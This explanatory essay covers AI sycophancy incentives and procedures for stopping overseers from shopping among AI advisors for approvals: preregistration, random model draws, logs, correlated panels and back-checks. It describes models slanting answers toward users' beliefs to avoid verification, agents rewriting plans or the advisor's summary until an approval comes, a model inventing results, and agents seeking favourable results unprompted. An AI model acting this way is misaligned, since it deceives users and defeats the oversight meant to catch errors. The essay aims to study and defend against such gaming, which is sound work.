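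In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show how uneven checking could give a developer a reason to make its model sycophantic, even if agreement earns no reward. In their theory, a developer has advertised its model's reliability, perhaps from its results in mathematics. A user then asks about a subject on which the model is less reliable. The user judges the model by its answer and sometimes checks that answer against the truth. The developer wants the model to look as reliable as advertised.

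Flattery would normally be a poor way for a developer to make a weaker model pass for a reliable one. A reliable advisor has good evidence of its own, so its answers often differ a lot from what the user expected. The developer would instead make the weaker model exaggerate, by moving its answers further from the user's expectation. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration remains the best policy if the user checks every answer at the same rate.

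The best policy can change if the user checks surprising answers more often. A check tends to expose the weaker model, because its answers usually land further from the truth. If answers close to the user's expectation attract few checks, the developer can gain by moving some of the model's answers in that direction. When the advertised reliability is close to perfect, the developer's best answer y is the one that minimizes

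c(y) × [v + (y − t)²]

where t is the model's honest estimate, v is the variance of the truth around that estimate, and c(y) is the chance that the user checks the answer.

Suppose a manager expects a project to cost $10 million, while the model's honest estimate is $12 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The manager checks 10% of answers that match the expectation, and the chance of a check rises by 10 percentage points for every $1 million of difference. The honest answer has a 30% chance of a check and an expected squared error of 1, which multiply to 0.30. An answer of $11.8 million has a 28% chance of a check and an expected squared error of 1.04, which multiply to about 0.29, so the developer does slightly better with the lower figure. If the variance were twice as large, the best answer would be about $11.6 million, so the model would shade its answer more when its estimate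 was less certain.

In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, a model is much less reliable than advertised. The user checks about a quarter of the surprising answers and hardly any of the expected ones. The developer's best policy is then to slant about 85% of the answers toward the user's belief.

This is a theory about incentives, and Cheng and Reshidi offer no evidence that any developer has followed such a policy. The theory could explain why sycophancy varies by topic, which other researchers have begun to document, but differences in training data might also explain it. The assumption about checking seems realistic for many overseers. Cheng and Reshidi point out that uneven checking can be rational for people who are held responsible for an error only if the advice led them to depart from the status quo. Their theory concerns answers that the user expects, and a manager may hope for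 an approval without expecting one. But a rejection means more work, so the manager will probably check it more closely either way.

If the theory is right, developers could stop rewarding agreement in training and still have a reason to make their models sycophantic. Checking all answers equally wouldn't make the models honest either, because developers would then gain by making them exaggerate.

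### How selection can steer an overseer

Developers also learn from users' reactions more directly. Cheng and Reshidi cite research showing that the people who compare answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with the user, and that models trained on users' feedback learn to exploit that feedback. They also note that OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update, which it blamed partly on giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The effect is the same as when a rating agency caters to its clients, even if nobody at the company asked for a more agreeable model.

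Usage figures can mislead a developer in a similar way. Suppose a manager uses two advisors, one that approves half of all plans and one that approves 80%. The manager stays with an advisor after an approval and switches after an objection. In the long run, 71% of the plans will go to the more lenient advisor, although neither has changed its standards. A developer that studied these figures would conclude that managers preferred the more lenient advisor, and might train its next model to be more lenient.

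So far, such pressure doesn't seem to be making consumer models steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Companies may already supply about as much agreement as most users like. But the messages concerned everyday decisions. The pressure could be stronger on tools that companies buy to approve AI agents' work, because the users of those tools would gain more from an approval.

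An overseer's choices can also benefit whoever proposed the plan. Bankers redesigned CDOs until they got the rating they wanted, and an AI agent told to fix every objection and resubmit its plan could do the same with almost no effort. Each new version gives a bad plan another chance to pass by mistake, as asking another advisor does. The chance of a mistaken approval would grow more slowly than with independent attempts, because the versions would resemble one another and some revisions would fix real problems. But a manager who saw only the last version and its approval couldn't tell whether the agent had made the plan safer or merely found wording that the advisor accepted.

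The agent may also write the summary that the advisor reads, and so influence the answer without contacting the advisor directly. Even without collusion, a plan that most of the advisors would have rejected can get through if the agent follows its instructions, each advisor gives an honest opinion, and the manager accepts the first approval.

Researchers have separately measured how much models disagree, how much they favor the user and which chatbots people prefer. Those measurements and the behavior of bond issuers and companies suggest that overseers would keep asking until they got an approval, and that worse plans would go ahead as a result, but this is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by giving managers plans with known flaws and paying them partly for finishing on time. They would have to record every question the managers asked, including those whose answers the managers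 ignored.

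## Setting up AI advice so that the answer cannot be picked

Most remedies for shopping in ratings and audits need a law or a regulator. With AI advice, a company can adopt similar rules by itself, because it controls the accounts through which its staff consult the models. The procedure has six steps:

| Step | Choice to make | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question and the decision rule before asking | How many approvals are enough, and what happens after an objection | Tested with AI, in research tasks |
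| 2. Let a third party or a lottery pick the model and the wording | A draw among existing models, or the next model to come out | Next model: tested with AI. Third party or lottery: carried over from audits |
| 3. Record every query and report the number with the answer | Who keeps the log | Carried over from finance |
| 4. Use a fixed panel and show all its answers | How many advisors, and which | Panels tested with AI, though not against shopping |
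| 5. Back-check a random sample against outcomes or experts | How many cases, and who checks them | Partly tested with AI |
| 6. Keep the renewal of the advisor out of the hands of the person advised | Who decides, and on what record | Carried over from audits, with some support from theory |

These studies each cover only part of the procedure, so how well the six steps work together is an open question.

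### Committing to the question, the rule and the model

The overseer first writes down the exact question, which answers will count as approval, and what will happen after an objection. Without a rule for objections, the overseer can still ask again and call it a clarification.

Scientists call this kind of commitment preregistration. It works in an ordinary study because the data don't exist yet when the researcher commits to a plan. It gives less protection with AI models, because a researcher can try many prompts on an existing model and then register the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the prompt wording, settings and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model that comes out afterward.

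The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries in which the second day was no lower in calories on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, looking for any that produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. A combination that produced such an effect on one model failed to do so on the next 74% of the time in the first task and 73% in the second.

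Some of those combinations had probably succeeded by luck. In the diary task, a combination that worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% success rate of all usable combinations in the study's detailed results. Searching for a good combination had therefore barely helped the researcher. In the review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so the search still helped.

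Preregistration stops a person from adding to the model's own errors, but it doesn't remove those errors. In the labeling tests described earlier, Baumann and colleagues found that even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses when nobody was trying to cheat.

Someone who registered a plan on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. That is too long for many decisions, but an existing model can be drawn at random immediately. If one eligible model in ten would approve a bad plan, an overseer who can choose the model will find it, while a random draw will select it 10% of the time. The overseer can still test the question on all the existing models before the draw, so someone else should also write the final wording. The best evidence for random assignment comes from Gujarat, where a larger reform included assigning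 pollution auditors at random.

The list of eligible models needs entry requirements, such as a minimum score on similar cases, and a rule for unusable answers. Without these, an overseer could discard an unwelcome answer as invalid. Thomas and colleagues include both in their template.

### Keeping a log that the overseer can't edit

For every query, the log should contain the exact wording, the documents supplied, the model's version and settings, and the full answer. Anyone who later relies on the approval should see the number of queries next to it. That number must include informal questions, since leaving them out would defeat its purpose, just as disclosure of shadow ratings fails if a banker can phone an agency off the record.

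Thomas and colleagues acknowledge a related loophole in which a researcher could privately register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. Some public registries block near-duplicate plans or publish every plan after a delay. A company's internal audit department could keep the log.

Staff can still consult a model on their own phones, so the decision rule should count only logged answers from the models drawn. Private queries would then be useful only for rehearsing the logged ones.

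### What a panel of models is worth

With a fixed panel, the overseer puts the same question to several models and has to show every answer. The panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because the models' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on choosing the better of two AI responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.44.

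Averaging the votes of n independent judges divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, averaging divides it by only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is therefore the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more judges like these cannot raise it above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

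Shared errors reduce what an overseer can gain by shopping, as shown earlier, but they also make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose each of nine advisors has a 10% chance of approving a bad plan, with the same model of shared errors as before:

| Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent advisors | Chance that at least one approves | Chance that a majority approves |
|---|---|---|---|
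| 0 | 9 | 61% | 0.1% |
| 0.21 | 3.4 | 40% | 4.0% |
| 0.44 | 2.0 | 28% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.44, a majority vote is only slightly safer than a single advisor, which would approve 10% of bad plans. It is much safer than letting the overseer rely on any one approval, which would approve 28% of them. So the main benefit of a fixed panel is that nobody can pick the answer.

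Even unanimous approval can be wrong. Kohli also gave the nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A board should therefore see how the panel split, not only that it approved.

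In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

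However, a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. That mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on one test, while a majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. On a test about the safety of answers, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the other three models scored 68.0%.

### Choosing a better advisor without choosing the answer

A fixed panel can be less accurate than the best single advisor. In Kohli's test with pairs of responses, the best single model was right 95.5% of the time and the panel's majority 92.7%. Kohli could identify the best model because the correct answers were known, and an overseer needs past cases with known answers to do the same. The overseer can legitimately choose an advisor for its record on those cases, provided they choose before anybody knows its answer to the present question.

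Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted examples to measure how accurate the models are and which errors they share. If a model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, its true error rate could be between about 6% and 17%, so 100 examples are enough to reject a poor model but not to rank two good ones.

Once the advisors are in use, someone independent has to check a random sample of their answers, including approvals that nobody questioned. A small sample of expert judgments can be more useful than a large number of AI answers. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, researchers who used only 100 human labels found a false effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for those who mixed human and AI labels without correcting for the models' errors. But a sample this small can miss rare failures. If 100 random approvals are all sound, as many as 3% of all approvals could still be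 bad.

The company should decide whether to renew an advisor based on the results of these checks. The overseer can report faults but shouldn't make the decision, for the same reason that managers shouldn't reappoint their own auditor. An overseer who controls renewal can replace a strict advisor without breaking the rules on any particular plan.

### When competition among AI providers helps the user

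Competition might make some of these precautions unnecessary. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that rival AI providers can be forced to give good advice even if none of them wants what the user wants. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

Here u is what an outcome is worth to the user, each U is what it is worth to one provider, and c is a constant. The weights w can't be negative. The user's interests then lie within the span of the providers' interests, even if they are far from those of any single provider.

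One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell one drug. The better drug for a patient is worth 10 to that patient and the other is worth 6. Each company values the patient's benefit, but also gains 5 when it makes the sale and loses 5 when its rival does. If a patient needs B's drug, a prescription for A's drug is worth 11 to A and 1 to B, an average of 6. A prescription for B's drug is worth 5 to A and 15 to B, an average of 10. The gains and losses from the sale cancel out, so the average equals the benefit to the patient.

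Now suppose half of the patients need each drug, and the doctor uses A's advisor, which always recommends A's drug. Company B gets an average of 3 per patient. If B offered an honest advisor, the doctor would notice that patients did better and switch, and B would get 10, so the biased advice can't last. In general, whenever the user does much worse than with honest advice, at least one provider would gain by offering it. If the weighted average matches the user's interests to within ε, the user loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned advisor.

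This version of the proof assumes that the user tries the advisors, picks the one that leads to the best results, and then uses it for every case. Suppose instead that the doctor prescribes A's drug out of habit and keeps whichever advisor agrees. B's honest advisor would disagree with the doctor on half of the patients and lose the business, so B would have no reason to offer it. An overseer who keeps only favorable answers removes the reward for honesty in the same way, and providers then compete to give favorable answers.

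The condition may fail when the question is whether to deploy an AI agent. AI companies generally earn more when their customers use more AI, so they may all prefer approval. If an approval is worth 2 to every provider, it adds 2 to every weighted average, so no choice of weights can cancel it. This is a reason to include a human expert with no stake in the sale.

The evidence for the theory so far comes from simulations and surveys, not from a real market. Collina and colleagues gave a model 100 different prompts and compared its movie ratings with people's. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had at least 70% less squared error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so a board can't get the benefit of competition just by taking a plain average of a panel's answers.

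*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the case of many users, shows that a similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can tailor their models to each one. If all users get the same model, in some cases the providers reveal almost nothing useful.

### One deployment, from question to record

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to approve repeat prescriptions without a pharmacist reading each one. The head of operations has to approve the deployment and wants it running before winter. The hospital's record might look like this:

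| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this plan have a flaw serious enough to delay it? Answer "go", "stop" or "can't tell", with reasons. |
| Rule | Three "go" answers approve the plan. After any other answer, a pharmacist outside the project rules on the objection in writing. The team may revise the plan twice. |
| Advisors | Internal audit lists six models that did well on 100 past plans, and draws three by lot. |
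| Wording | Internal audit writes two versions of the question and draws one. |
| First round | Go, go, stop. The objection is that the agent can't see recent kidney tests. |
| Ruling | The pharmacist upholds the objection. |
| Change | The agent now sends patients with a new kidney test to a pharmacist. |
| Second round | The other three models read the whole revised plan: go, go, go. |
| Count | Six queries, five approvals, one objection |
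| Back-check | A pharmacist rereads 100 random approvals in the first month. |
| Renewal | Internal audit reviews the models' record after a year. |

The head of operations still makes the final decision and can refuse a plan that all the models cleared. But the board can see that the approval came after one objection and how the hospital responded to it.

Suppose each of the three models wrongly approves 10% of bad plans and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, and their errors have the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured. All three would approve a bad plan 4.5% of the time. If the head of operations needed only one approval to proceed, 16% of bad plans would get through.

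The stricter rule also delays good plans, since 16% of them would draw at least one objection. A hospital that considers 50 good plans a year would need a pharmacist to rule on about eight of them. Most of the expense is the pharmacist's and internal audit's time. For a decision that is easy to reverse, one advisor chosen in advance and a log may be enough.

### Signs of evasion

A team that can't pick its advisor can still rewrite its plan until the advisor approves it. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested this on 984 scientific papers in *Review Arcade*. A model reviewed each paper, and the same model then edited it in response, for up to ten rounds. In some settings the model could make only superficial changes, while in another it could invent results. Such editing could work in specific scenarios, raising the overall scores of 36% of the papers.

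A better score doesn't necessarily mean a better document. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), the scores of AI-written patent drafts kept rising through four rounds of revision guided by an AI judge, from 5.43 to 6.71 in one version of the test. The paper warns against assuming that professionals would see the same improvement.

Revision fixes some kinds of problem much better than others. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that revised rejected papers in response to reviews. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the authors had carried out the work, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. So a team could plausibly have fixed a missing kidney test between two rounds. But if an objection that no agent should have this authority at all disappears after a rewrite, the board should ask why.

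The number of versions is the first thing to check. If each round gave a bad plan a fresh 4.5% chance of passing, ten rounds would give it a 37% chance. The limit on revisions in the hospital's rule keeps this risk down. Other signs follow from the weak points of the procedure:

- The description of the plan changes between rounds, but the system doesn't.
- The team splits one deployment into several small ones that don't need approval.
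- Requests for an urgent exception tend to come soon after an objection.
- The first logged version already answers objections that no logged advisor has raised, which may mean that the team rehearsed it elsewhere.

Thomas and colleagues cite research in which AI research agents searched for favorable results without being told to. An AI agent that proposes a plan should therefore have no access to the panel, and before the next round a person should confirm that each claimed fix exists in the system.
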